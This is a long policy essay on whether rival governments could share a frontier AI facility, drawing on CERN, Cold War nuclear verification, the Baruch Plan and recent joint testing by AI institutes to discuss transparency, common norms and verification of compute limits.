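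Brundage also proposes a security measure that would limit what members can see. If all staff know every new algorithm, one defector can take them all to a rival project, so he would experiment with dividing the knowledge among separate teams. He recognises that too much division could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. A member could also use security as a reason to staff a sensitive team with its own citizens. Governments already restrict research by citizenship, even among allies. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, notes that US law bars Japanese nationals from sensitive US-sponsored research.

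Staff may also owe their loyalty to the facility. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and forbids member states to try to influence them (Article VI). A government therefore cannot properly send a physicist to Geneva with a list of things to find out. It loses little by this, because CERN publishes its results. In an AI facility with secrets, the same rule would make staff more credible as whistleblowers but less useful as a regular source for their governments.

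Shared records of training runs could inform governments more regularly. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) designed reporting rules for a project run by the US government alone, but an international board could use them too. Technical teams would report at fixed intervals, perhaps every quarter, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. They would also report each time "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra processing power, grew by a set factor. She found that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used factors of two, four and six respectively. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, these factors would trigger six, three and two reports.

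Urgent findings would need a faster route. Hastings-Woodhouse uses CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence, as a template. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. With a similar system, all members of a shared facility could learn of a sudden jump in ability on the same day. However, the records would cover only the facility's own training runs, and the automatic reports would cover only the capabilities on the list. A member that wanted to hide a model's ability to break codes could argue for leaving codebreaking off the list.

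Joint budgets give members slower and less detailed information. CERN's Council, in which each state has one vote, adopts the budget, reviews spending and publishes audited accounts every year. Members of an AI facility could use its accounts for chips, electricity and salaries to estimate how large a model it was able to train, but the model might be months old by the time the accounts appeared. The accounts would also leave out whatever members spent at home. CERN's states pay only for the programmes they join and generally have no vote on the internal affairs of other programmes. Under a similar rule, a few members of an AI facility could run a programme that the rest could not direct, though they could see its cost.

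Members would learn much more about a model's abilities by using it before release. Brundage observed that AI companies generally did not let competitors test their models before public release. He proposes that the companies "red-team" one another's models, deliberately trying to make them fail or cause harm. Outside scientists could study a model's internal workings at the site, or through specially designed interfaces, without receiving the weights. Chatham House adds that a CERN-like body could involve researchers from countries that lack computing power of their own.

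Rival governments could arrange some of this without a shared facility. In China Daily in November 2025, Daniel Castro proposed joint American and Chinese red-team exercises, which he thought would require technical competence but no trust. ITIF's *China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025) reports that he compared such work to US-Soviet collaboration on nuclear safety. But in such an exercise, each side tests whatever model the other brings, which may not be its best. At a joint laboratory, both sides would have watched the model being made. In the US-Chinese laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose, both countries would know the base model well, but neither would know what the other had trained its own version to do unless both also watched that later training.

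Finally, staff return home with an idea of which methods work, how much compute these need and which problems nobody has solved. Goldstein and Salib compare this to Silicon Valley house parties, where engineers from competing companies pick up one another's ideas. They welcome such leaks between rival states that need to advance together, though the companies would rather prevent them. A researcher just back from the joint laboratory could also tell a government whether a rumoured breakthrough was plausible. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, and members can limit what they give away. A government could keep its best researchers at home and send competent people who know nothing about its national programme, so that they learn from their colleagues but have little to reveal.

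### Why CERN could be open

Under Article II of CERN's Convention, the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and its results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". Both rules appear in the British government's printed copy of the original treaty, FCDO (1960). Article III requires member states to make it easier for people and relevant scientific information to move between them, but no state has to share information if it judges that doing so would harm its security.

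The Convention therefore makes the laboratory's work open but lets members keep their other work secret. Britain had already tested an atomic bomb when it signed in 1953, and France tested its first in 1960. The Convention did not require either country to tell the other members about its weapons.

Cost was one reason to accept an open laboratory. The French diplomat François de Rose chaired the 1951 conference where European governments decided to set up CERN's founding council. In *Origins* (2014), he recalls talking with Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Oppenheimer warned him that fundamental physics would soon cost more than any European country could afford alone, and that it would be unhealthy if Europeans had to go to the United States or the Soviet Union to do it. People had also feared nuclear science since Hiroshima, and military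 secrecy had cut laboratories off from one another. De Rose says the founders wanted to restore free communication. CERN's *Our History* adds that they hoped to stop scientists leaving for America and to help unite Europe after the war.

CERN's founders could promise openness partly because they left out the most sensitive equipment. According to *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (Krige, 2004), people in the late 1940s did not yet distinguish high-energy physics from the science behind bombs and power stations. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed regional research centres at a UNESCO meeting in Florence. His model was Brookhaven, a laboratory near New York that nine universities had set up together. Brookhaven was still assembling a large particle accelerator and was about to start up a nuclear reactor, but Rabi insisted that the European laboratory should have no reactor.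 Because reactors mattered for energy and weapons, he expected each government to put its own interests, and its private dealings with Washington, ahead of the joint project. The French were promoting a reactor, which would necessarily have excluded West Germany, according to Krige's *CERN's early history revisited*.

Krige explains that the United States supported the laboratory partly to revive German science inside a European organisation that would limit it to non-military research. President Truman had recently backed the hydrogen bomb, and the physicist Edward Teller thought at least a quarter of American physicists should do war work. If Europeans did the basic research and published it, Americans could use the results. A 1950 State Department report, by a panel that included Rabi, also recommended using open scientific discussion to find out discreetly what Soviet and other foreign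 scientists could do. Krige concludes that CERN could serve as a base for informal intelligence gathering. His evidence is about what officials hoped for, and he gives no example of anyone learning a secret there.

Krige's account also puts the United States at the centre of a story that had begun in Europe. Schopper, a former head of CERN, replied in *CERN's early history revisited* (2005) that Rabi had essentially summarised two earlier European initiatives. De Rose remembered that he and a colleague had begun visiting research centres to promote the idea early in 1950, which supports Schopper. Krige answered that he had not been trying to decide who deserved the credit. The two accounts are compatible, since European physicists wanted an accelerator they could not afford separately, and the American government had several reasons to encourage them.

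### Where the comparison with AI fails

Frazier doubts that governments could repeat CERN's success with AI, because CERN was founded by a small group of nearby countries that shared certain values. The group was more varied than this suggests. The official record of the 1953 conference, Overheid.nl (1953), lists communist Yugoslavia and neutral Sweden and Switzerland alongside members of NATO, and France and West Germany had been enemies eight years earlier. But West Germany was a defeated country under Allied controls, and the Soviet Union was not a member. CERN is therefore better evidence of how former enemies can reconcile than of how current rivals would share a laboratory.

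The subject of the research is a more serious difference. Frazier thinks the path from particle collisions to weapons is very indirect, if it exists at all, whereas governments openly want AI for defence and economic growth. Forethought looked beyond CERN for a model partly because AGI would be a general-purpose technology with mainly commercial uses. CERN's founders could leave out the reactor and still have an important laboratory, but nobody can remove the militarily useful part of a frontier model as easily, because the same programming skill helps people repair software and attack it. The closest equivalent would be to study only older models, but members would then learn little about the state of the art.

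CERN could also welcome visitors because they could not easily copy its machines. A physicist who knew every detail of its first large accelerator would still have needed a government willing to spend years building another. Model weights are easy to copy, so an AI facility would have to limit access much more strictly than CERN, and each limit would reduce what members could see.

Frazier reports that several member states closed their national physics laboratories and moved the staff and money to CERN. This gave CERN another advantage, because physicists there could see much of what those countries were doing in the field. Frazier thinks governments are unlikely to give up their AI resources in the same way, since so many of them want to lead. If they kept their best laboratories at home, members of a shared facility could see everything inside it and still miss most of the important work.

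### Scientific exchange in the nuclear arms race

The early nuclear programmes are a better comparison in this respect, because scientists exchanged knowledge about a technology that their governments were also using for weapons. Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* describes how the United States began offering foreign researchers radioactive isotopes from its reactors in 1947. Recipients had to report on their work every six months and publish the results if possible. They also had to let qualified scientists of any nationality visit and see how they were using the isotopes. Lewis Strauss, one of the officials in charge, objected that isotopes could help foreign industries that would matter in a war. His colleagues thought access to foreign laboratories would make the United States safer.

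The exchange became much larger in August 1955, when more than 1,400 delegates from 73 countries met in Geneva to discuss peaceful uses of atomic energy. For the first time since the war, Soviet and American researchers could talk fairly openly about reactors. The American delegates were surprised by how competent their Soviet colleagues were and how many students the Soviet Union was training, because many in the West had assumed that Soviet science depended on spies and captured Germans. They also heard from the Soviet physicist Vladimir Veksler about a huge, nearly finished accelerator. The twelve days of conversation corrected a serious misjudgment of Soviet science, although some Americans reacted by demanding more money to stay ahead.

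Each government still chose what to show. The main American exhibit was a small working reactor that qualified visitors could operate. Meanwhile, the American nuclear arsenal grew from 841 weapons in 1952 to 18,638 in 1960. The scientists who explained the reactor may have been sincere, but a visitor who judged American nuclear policy by it would have been badly misled.

### From joint work to trust

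Veksler said afterwards that the conference had strengthened "mutual understanding and good will". People often hope for something similar from a shared AI facility, on the grounds that joint work shows intentions and therefore builds trust. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Members can see what the others do at the facility.
2. What a state does there shows what it intends there.
3. What it does there represents what it does elsewhere.
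4. Its intentions will last.
5. What the members learn about one another will reassure them.

How much members can see depends on the facility's rules. They would see a good deal if they worked in mixed teams and kept common records, but much less if each country had its own team.

Even conduct that everyone can see may have several explanations. Brundage worries that a country with a secret AI project could use its vote to slow the joint project while its own caught up. Its delegates would call for caution, just as delegates sincerely worried about safety would. Governments also had different reasons for supporting CERN, ranging from saving money to containing Germany.

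The weakest premise is that a state's work in the facility represents its work outside. A government with a secret project has good reason to behave well where others are watching, so good behaviour is informative only if a cheat would find it hard to imitate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a member thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a secret project, and the rival then cooperates perfectly for a year. If 95% of honest states and 90% of states with a secret project would have done so, the member should lower its estimate only to about 19%. But if cooperation requires a state to hand over most of its chips and its best researchers, and only 30% of states with a secret project could manage that, the estimate should fall to about 7%.

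Members can see only the compute that others commit to the shared facility, which is a problem when the facility starts small. Brundage suggests that one company might commit 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then go up to 3%. Governments could build up their commitments in a similar way. Nobody would take a large risk, but at that stage at least 97% of each participant's compute would still be hidden from the others. CERN's members made a more convincing commitment when they closed laboratories at home.

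Intentions can also change. A scientist who has worked with foreign colleagues for five years may understand their current government well but be unable to predict the intentions of the next one. The truth is not always reassuring either, because a member may learn that its rival is further ahead than it had thought.

A shared facility could be useful even if it never produced trust. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review argues that trust between the United States and China is unrealistic but that "mutual visibility" is achievable. It quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who expects that without such visibility each side will assume the other is sacrificing safety in a reckless race. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes regular meetings between the two governments' technical experts and would postpone red lines and limits on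 releasing models until the meetings had restored a minimum of trust. The 1955 conference supports the more modest hope of visibility without trust. It gave American scientists a better idea of what Soviet scientists could do, but not of what the Soviet government would do with the knowledge.

Members mainly learn in this way that their rivals can do at least as much as the joint laboratory. Cautious governments worry more about the most their rivals might be able to do. Returning staff can explain which rumours are technically implausible, but they cannot rule out a discovery that nobody at the facility has made. The gap between what the laboratory can do and what rivals might be able to do would be small if the laboratory were the best in the world, as Goldstein and Salib intend, and its members had few chips and researchers left to overtake it with.

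## How joint work produces common norms, and how far they hold

Scientists who share a laboratory have to agree on how to test a model, when to stop a training run, and which experiments require permission. Some of these rules may become norms, which are shared standards of conduct that people keep partly because others expect them to.

If an engineer deletes the record of a failed test and her colleagues protest, although no law forbids it, they are enforcing a norm. A norm differs from a habit, which involves no expectations, so nobody minds if she files her test records on Mondays instead of Fridays. It also differs from a treaty duty, which binds a state whose government has consented to it, even if nobody in the country believes in it. Supporters of shared facilities hope that staff will take the facility's norms home, and that their governments will follow them even in work that nobody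 at the facility sees.

### How a facility makes norms

Test procedures are the norms most likely to become common, because staff need them every day. Two teams can compare their results only if they question the model and score its answers in the same way. Once they agree on a procedure, a team that departs from it has to explain why.

A facility would also need a single threshold for stopping a training run, whereas companies now have several. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that some of these thresholds were vague. Anthropic had not yet defined the abilities that would put a model at its fourth safety level, and xAI had named its tests but not the scores that would trigger a response. For a US government project, she recommends setting the halting thresholds in advance and requiring reports well before a model reaches them. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause.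 Before each new stage, developers would have to show a board of technical experts that going ahead was safe, and the board's decision would be binding.

The first few decisions at an international facility would matter most in setting its norms. If the first model to cross the threshold got an exemption, staff would learn that the threshold was negotiable. If the facility stopped several runs and restarted them only after review, a director who later wanted to skip the review would face objections from colleagues of every nationality.

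Joint review of dangerous experiments could work similarly. Suppose a team wants to remove a model's safeguards to test how much it could help someone design a pathogen. Reviewers from several countries would decide whether the knowledge was worth the risk and which precautions to require. The next team would cite that decision, and over some years such decisions would form a body of precedent that treaty negotiators could not have written in advance.

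Staff then carry these standards home. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas called such networks "epistemic communities", meaning professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, ways of judging evidence and a policy aim. They have most influence when governments are uncertain and ask them for advice. Emanuel Adler gave the best-known example the same year. American strategists developed the idea of nuclear arms control around 1960 and discussed it with Soviet scientists, and Adler argued that this helped produce the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. But the two governments had other reasons to sign, including the cost of the defences, so it is hard to tell how much the experts contributed.

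### Twenty years of joint seismology

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Both were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The talks failed, and that year's treaty left underground tests legal.

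In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could detect and identify seismic events together (Ringdal 1994). The group designed a worldwide monitoring system but did not have to decide whether to ban nuclear tests. It tried the system out in three large exercises, which began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. In the second, countries exchanged full recordings of ground movement as well as summary measurements. A report to the Conference on Disarmament lists American, Soviet, Chinese, Indian, Pakistani and Iranian experts among those who contributed national studies to the group.

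The diplomats who negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996 could adopt a system that scientists had already tested. Some of the people involved in that earlier work also worked on the treaty. According to the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR, Svein Mykkeltveit was a delegate to the group from 1986 and helped plan its last exercise. His colleague Frode Ringdal led verification work for the treaty's preparatory commission from 1997 to 2016, and in 1999 he started a five-year effort to calibrate the new network with specialists from about twenty countries.

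The monitoring system now has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337, according to KNDC, Kazakhstan's monitoring centre. The treaty is still not in force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States, Russia and China, have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification. Their experts helped agree on how to detect an explosion, but that did not commit their governments to a ban. Even so, North Korea was the only country to test a nuclear weapon openly between 1999 and 2024. The norm against testing therefore held for a long time without a treaty in force, although the main powers had already tested a great deal and could use computer simulations instead.

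Daley considers the group an imperfect model for AI because it took two decades and worked within an existing system of arms control. He suggests short, revisable rounds of joint testing, which might begin as parallel national or unofficial exercises.

### Two nuclear explosions in 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union moved much faster when they had a single question to settle. In 1974 they had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they had not ratified it because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. Three American presidents had maintained that measurements from a distance could not show for certain whether a Soviet test exceeded the limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. The United States preferred CORRTEX, which uses a cable buried near the bomb.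 The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows the size of the explosion. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try the rival methods on real explosions at each other's test sites.

They carried out this Joint Verification Experiment in Nevada on 17 August 1988 (White House statement, Reagan Library, 1988) and at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Scientists from both countries measured both explosions. On the day of the second, the White House declared that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive (White House statement, Reagan Library, 1988). That was too soon for a full analysis, and the United States had favoured the method from the start. But the two sides later agreed on verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990 (*Lab-to-Lab*, James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies).

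The experiment was also the first time scientists from the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories had worked together, according to the same centre's *Joint Verification Experiment*. Their own programmes would have to follow the new rules, so the standard did not have to be passed from civilian laboratories to military ones. The Americans also obtained Soviet yields and geological data, which one of them told the Los Angeles Times they had never seen before (*Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*). The Nevada explosion cost $25 million, well within the usual range for an American test.

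The agreement was narrow. Both countries had accepted the limit fourteen years earlier and could go on testing weapons below it. They still needed only a shared way of measuring, and the joint work gave them one.

### What the AI institutes have agreed on

Government AI institutes have begun to develop shared measurements too. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on a standard set of school mathematics problems. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, Britain's 94.8% and America's 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and records and found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on how long the answers could be. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*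 (2024).

A reading test produced a wider gap, because the teams had given the model different instructions. The British score was 73.3, the Singaporean 77.5 and the American 82.7. If the test had measured a dangerous ability and the teams had agreed to stop training at a score of 80, only the American team would have stopped. A common threshold is therefore of little use unless the teams also run the test in the same way.

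The institutes next tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led this exercise, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The same group then tested whether AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, would commit fraud, leak private information or help with cyberattacks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). For the fraud and leak tests, the institutes applied lessons from the previous exercise, such as having two models judge the results instead of one. They mainly aimed to improve the methods, not to find out how dangerous the agents were.

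This work has led to written standards. The British AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that by February 2026 the network had listed eight points of consensus and five open questions. Members agreed, for instance, that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat a test, but they had not settled what information to share. In July the network completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers how to choose a test, run it and draw out a model's full ability. The guidance does not cover tests of agents, deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards or the interpretation of results. The network plans to turn to agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

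The institutes have therefore made progress on how to measure a model, but have not agreed on which result should stop its development. China is not a member of the network. The United States is, but it is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise. In a statement from NIST (2026), the American standards agency, the US institute promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. In December 2025 the network also changed its mandate and removed the word "safety" from its name, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

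Researchers have found it easier to include China in unofficial meetings than in official ones. More than 100 people from universities, companies and governments, including Chinese and American researchers, discussed priorities for AI safety research at a conference in Singapore in April 2025. The resulting Singapore Consensus covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of them after release. It is a research agenda and sets no rules for laboratories to follow.

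Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial US-Chinese talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The talks' output includes three reports on terminology. The two governments then held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xiao and Sun work at the Tsinghua centre that helps run the talks, so they have an interest in the talks' success, and the order of events does not show that the talks led to the agreements. But negotiating officials can at least use definitions that experts from both countries have already discussed.

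### The work that rivals can share most safely

The institutes chose subjects such as school mathematics and fraud, which reveal few state secrets. Rivals would find it harder to cooperate on more sensitive subjects. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of safety research by asking whether cooperation in each might advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or give a partner the opportunity to do harm. The paper judges two of the areas easier to share than the other two, based on reasoning about these risks and not on experiments.

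| Area | Judgement of Bucknall and colleagues | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Easier | They can confirm claims without revealing much else, though a partner might build in a hidden way to cheat |
| Protocols and best practices | Easier | They mostly write down what all sides know, and nobody needs access to a model |
| Shared infrastructure | Harder | A partner could misuse the chips or tamper with the system |
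| Evaluations | Harder | They can reveal how to get more out of a model, or secrets about fields such as cyberattack |

A shared facility that builds frontier AI falls mostly into the harder half of this table, because it is infrastructure and its staff would have to evaluate its most dangerous models. The easier work does not need a joint laboratory. The seismologists used national stations and exchanged data, and the 1988 experiment took place at two national test sites. Governments could therefore start with protocols and verification methods, and would lose little if they never built a facility together.

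A facility could add experience of making decisions about unreleased models, such as when to stop a run. People can get used to obeying a stopping rule written by a committee only by training models together. Neither precedent shows that rivals would manage this. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against the harder areas, and they note that shared infrastructure has the advantage of making a rival's progress on it easier to detect. They also suggest that a shared research cluster could serve as a trial of verification methods.

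### People who never worked there

Most of the people whose conduct matters would never work at the facility. Norms depend on colleagues who notice violations and whose opinion the violator cares about. An officer on a secret military project answers to commanders, and outside scientists cannot object to work they know nothing about. Even a treaty obligation may not be enough to prevent such work, since the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons.

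A norm can still reach soldiers and spies if their superiors adopt it. The two presidents who reached the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons commanded the forces concerned, but the understanding was narrow. Sun thinks it would be unrealistic to keep AI out of nuclear command and communications altogether, and expects both countries to find it difficult to be open about such systems. A norm can also reach the military if its own experts are involved, as they were in the 1988 experiment. A facility that admits only civilian researchers, as CERN's founders intended, is less threatening but loses this connection to the military.

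Companies are easier to reach, because they care about their reputations and many of their researchers would know people at the facility. But they also obey their governments. For several years leading developers voluntarily let Britain's AI Security Institute test models before release. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them, and that Anthropic had already withheld one. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies". Less than three weeks later the administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

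The norm gave way to a mere request between close allies. Some governments want something firmer. Also in September, the Dutch government published a call by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

CERN faced a much harder test when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Soviet and then Russian physicists had worked with the laboratory since the 1960s. Within two weeks CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status, and it later decided not to renew the cooperation agreement, which ended on 30 November 2024. This affected several hundred researchers at Russian institutes. Half a century of joint work had not restrained the Russian government, nor was it reasonable to expect it to, since physicists had no say in the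 decision to invade. Thousands of Russian scientists signed an open letter against the war, while the country's union of university rectors publicly supported it.

Some of the laboratory's norms survived in a weaker form. For about a year, the large experiments at CERN's collider held back papers from journals because their members could not agree on how to list colleagues at Russian institutes. They eventually listed the scientists' names without their institutes. Researchers who found posts in other countries could continue their work, and CERN also kept its agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow, that Russia largely funds. The physicists kept the norm of crediting colleagues, but they could not keep the laboratory open to everyone once its member governments had decided otherwise.

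CERN could do without Russia, which had never been a member state. A facility shared by the United States and China could not replace either country so easily. If one of them started a war, the other would have to either end the joint work, and with it the restraint it had encouraged, or keep building frontier AI with an aggressor.

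## How a shared facility changes what has to be verified

Governments that share a facility may also want promises about what the others do elsewhere. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps a specific commitment, and a state can have a great deal of transparency without it. Suppose two countries run a joint laboratory and have each promised not to train large models anywhere else. Their engineers may know the joint model well, but that is no evidence of what either country does in buildings the engineers never enter. An inspector who counts the chips in another data centre would help verify the promise, even if she could not explain how a model works.

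### What inspectors would have to find out

How much such an inspector has to learn depends on what the treaty forbids. If large-scale training is legal everywhere under certain rules, an inspector who finds 50,000 chips in use cannot tell from that alone whether the rules are being broken. The inspector must also learn which model the chips are training, with what data and code, and how the model performs in tests. Developers and defence ministries guard exactly this information. The Consortium in *AI 2040* would accept this difficulty, since companies would keep training models in data centres that foreign auditors could enter.

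If large-scale training is legal only in the shared facility, inspectors can ignore most of those details and need only find out whether another large cluster is training a model. If one is, its owner cannot defend the training by showing that the model is harmless. This is the main argument for an exclusive facility, and it becomes stronger as the ban becomes broader.

| Rule | What inspectors must learn about a cluster outside the facility | What the rule costs civilians |
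|---|---|---|
| Anyone may train large models under safety rules | Which model it is training, with what data and code, and how the model performs | Little |
| Only the facility may train large models, but others may run finished ones | Whether it is training or only running models | Private frontier development |
| Only the facility may have large clusters | Whether it exists | Private frontier development and much of the large-scale use of AI |

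MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI broadly follow the second rule. Data centres elsewhere would still run finished models for millions of customers, often on the same kinds of chip, so inspectors would have to tell training from ordinary use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests limiting the connections between chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The slow connections could carry written answers, but not the constant weight updates that a large training run needs to exchange. Inspectors could then check the wiring without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably need only minor changes to existing technology.

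Forethought's draft treaty allows the organisation to approve training runs outside the facility. These exceptions would make verification harder, because inspectors would again have to learn what a cluster was computing before the organisation could approve a run.

A broader ban also rules out more useful activity. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) give an example in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* from the years between the world wars, when governments failed to limit their land forces. Those governments could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, which would have removed the need to tell military ones from civilian ones. Cheating would have been easier to spot, but their economies would have lost the use of cars and lorries.

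### The international authority of 1946

American officials worked through the same problem soon after the first atomic bombs. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants to propose a way of controlling atomic energy. They were Robert Oppenheimer, three industrial executives, and their chairman, David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power and development agency. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, the consultants unanimously rejected a system that relied on inspection alone.

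Barnard and colleagues first tried to design an inspection system that would let countries produce nuclear fuel but not put it in bombs. Because the peaceful and military processes are nearly identical for much of their course, inspectors would have had to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single uranium enrichment plant. These inspectors would have had to question people of any rank and keep track of where scientists, probably including students, worked. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want such a job. They also expected constant friction, since each inspection would challenge the host country's good faith. The countries would still be competing, and each would have a reason to start a secret programme because it suspected the others of having one.

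Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would carry out the dangerous activities itself and leave safer ones to countries and companies. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in the chapter reproduced by Atomic Archive, explains how this would simplify inspection. When any country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to discover what each mine's output is for. Under the proposal, only the authority could mine it, so the opening of any other mine would be a "red light" even without evidence of misuse. Barnard and colleagues still considered inspection vital, but they wanted to reduce it to a task that people could actually perform.

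The consultants had a second reason to put development and inspection in the same organisation. Inspectors cannot look for a factory if they have never heard of the principle it works on, and a body that only polices others would soon fall behind them. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee were enormous, but the consultants warned that no law of nature required such plants to be so large.

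The same reasoning applies even more strongly to AI, because a better algorithm can reduce the size of the cluster needed for a forbidden training run. Researchers at a shared facility might be the first to notice such a change and could tell inspectors what to look for. But inspectors who worked for a developer would also be unusually able to copy what they saw.

The 1946 plan depended on uranium being indispensable and scarce. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that control would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Advanced chips are scarce in a similar way. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each nuclear-related good under international export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. The comparison becomes weaker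 over time. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium needed to build a bomb, but nobody knows the minimum number of chips needed for a dangerous model.

An illegal mine would also have been easier to recognise as illegal than an illegal data centre, because the 1946 plan left countries no lawful reason to open a mine, while most plans for a shared AI facility would still let them build data centres for many purposes.

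### What Baruch changed and why the plan failed

Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, turned the consultants' ideas into a formal proposal. He kept the central feature, an international authority that would own and control all uranium mining, processing and enrichment, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The consultants had deliberately said nothing about enforcement or the great powers' veto in the UN Security Council. Baruch added specific penalties for violations, such as illegally owning an atomic bomb, and wanted a simple majority to impose them with no right of veto, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

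The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto and objected to automatic sanctions. Its own proposal reversed the plan's order, so that states would first ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within six months (*Baruch Plan*). At the end of December 1946, the commission adopted Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, in *1946*). But the plan had effectively failed by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *international control*, and the United States and the Soviet Union continued their weapons programmes.

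The veto was the most visible point of disagreement, but resolving it might not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, a Soviet diplomat who took part in the negotiations, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his weapons either (Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*).

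The American sequence would have been hard for any rival to accept. In a letter introducing the consultants' report, Acheson's committee said the authority could take over raw materials first, then industrial plants and finally explosives. The United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but not necessarily when the authority began work. The Soviet Union could therefore have lost control of its uranium while the United States was still adding to its arsenal.

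None of this shows that the authority would have missed an illegal mine. Exclusivity makes violations easier to see, but it doesn't give states a reason to join, or settle who punishes violators and what the leading country gives up on the first day. For AI, the last question would be whether the leader could keep using the models it already had. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a review of the years 1944 to 1951, finds that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support. The Baruch Plan won ten votes, but not the vote of the Soviet Union, the country it most needed to bind.

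### The tools for checking

Inspectors looking for forbidden training would probably start with the chips. Belfield would give every advanced chip a unique identity and enter it in an international register. Auditors would follow each chip from owner to owner and make random checks. They could also compare the register with the factories' output, and a gap would suggest that someone had diverted chips. Chips sold before the register began are harder to account for, because their owners would have to declare them and inspectors would have to confirm that the declarations were complete.

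Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres. Secret sites may be hard to find, and better distributed training methods will let several small sites work as one. The chip supply chain is narrow and easier to watch.

Next, inspectors would visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. These inspections could begin as soon as governments granted access. Later, a server in a known place might check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a millisecond cannot be more than 150 kilometres from the server. However, the chip would sign its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

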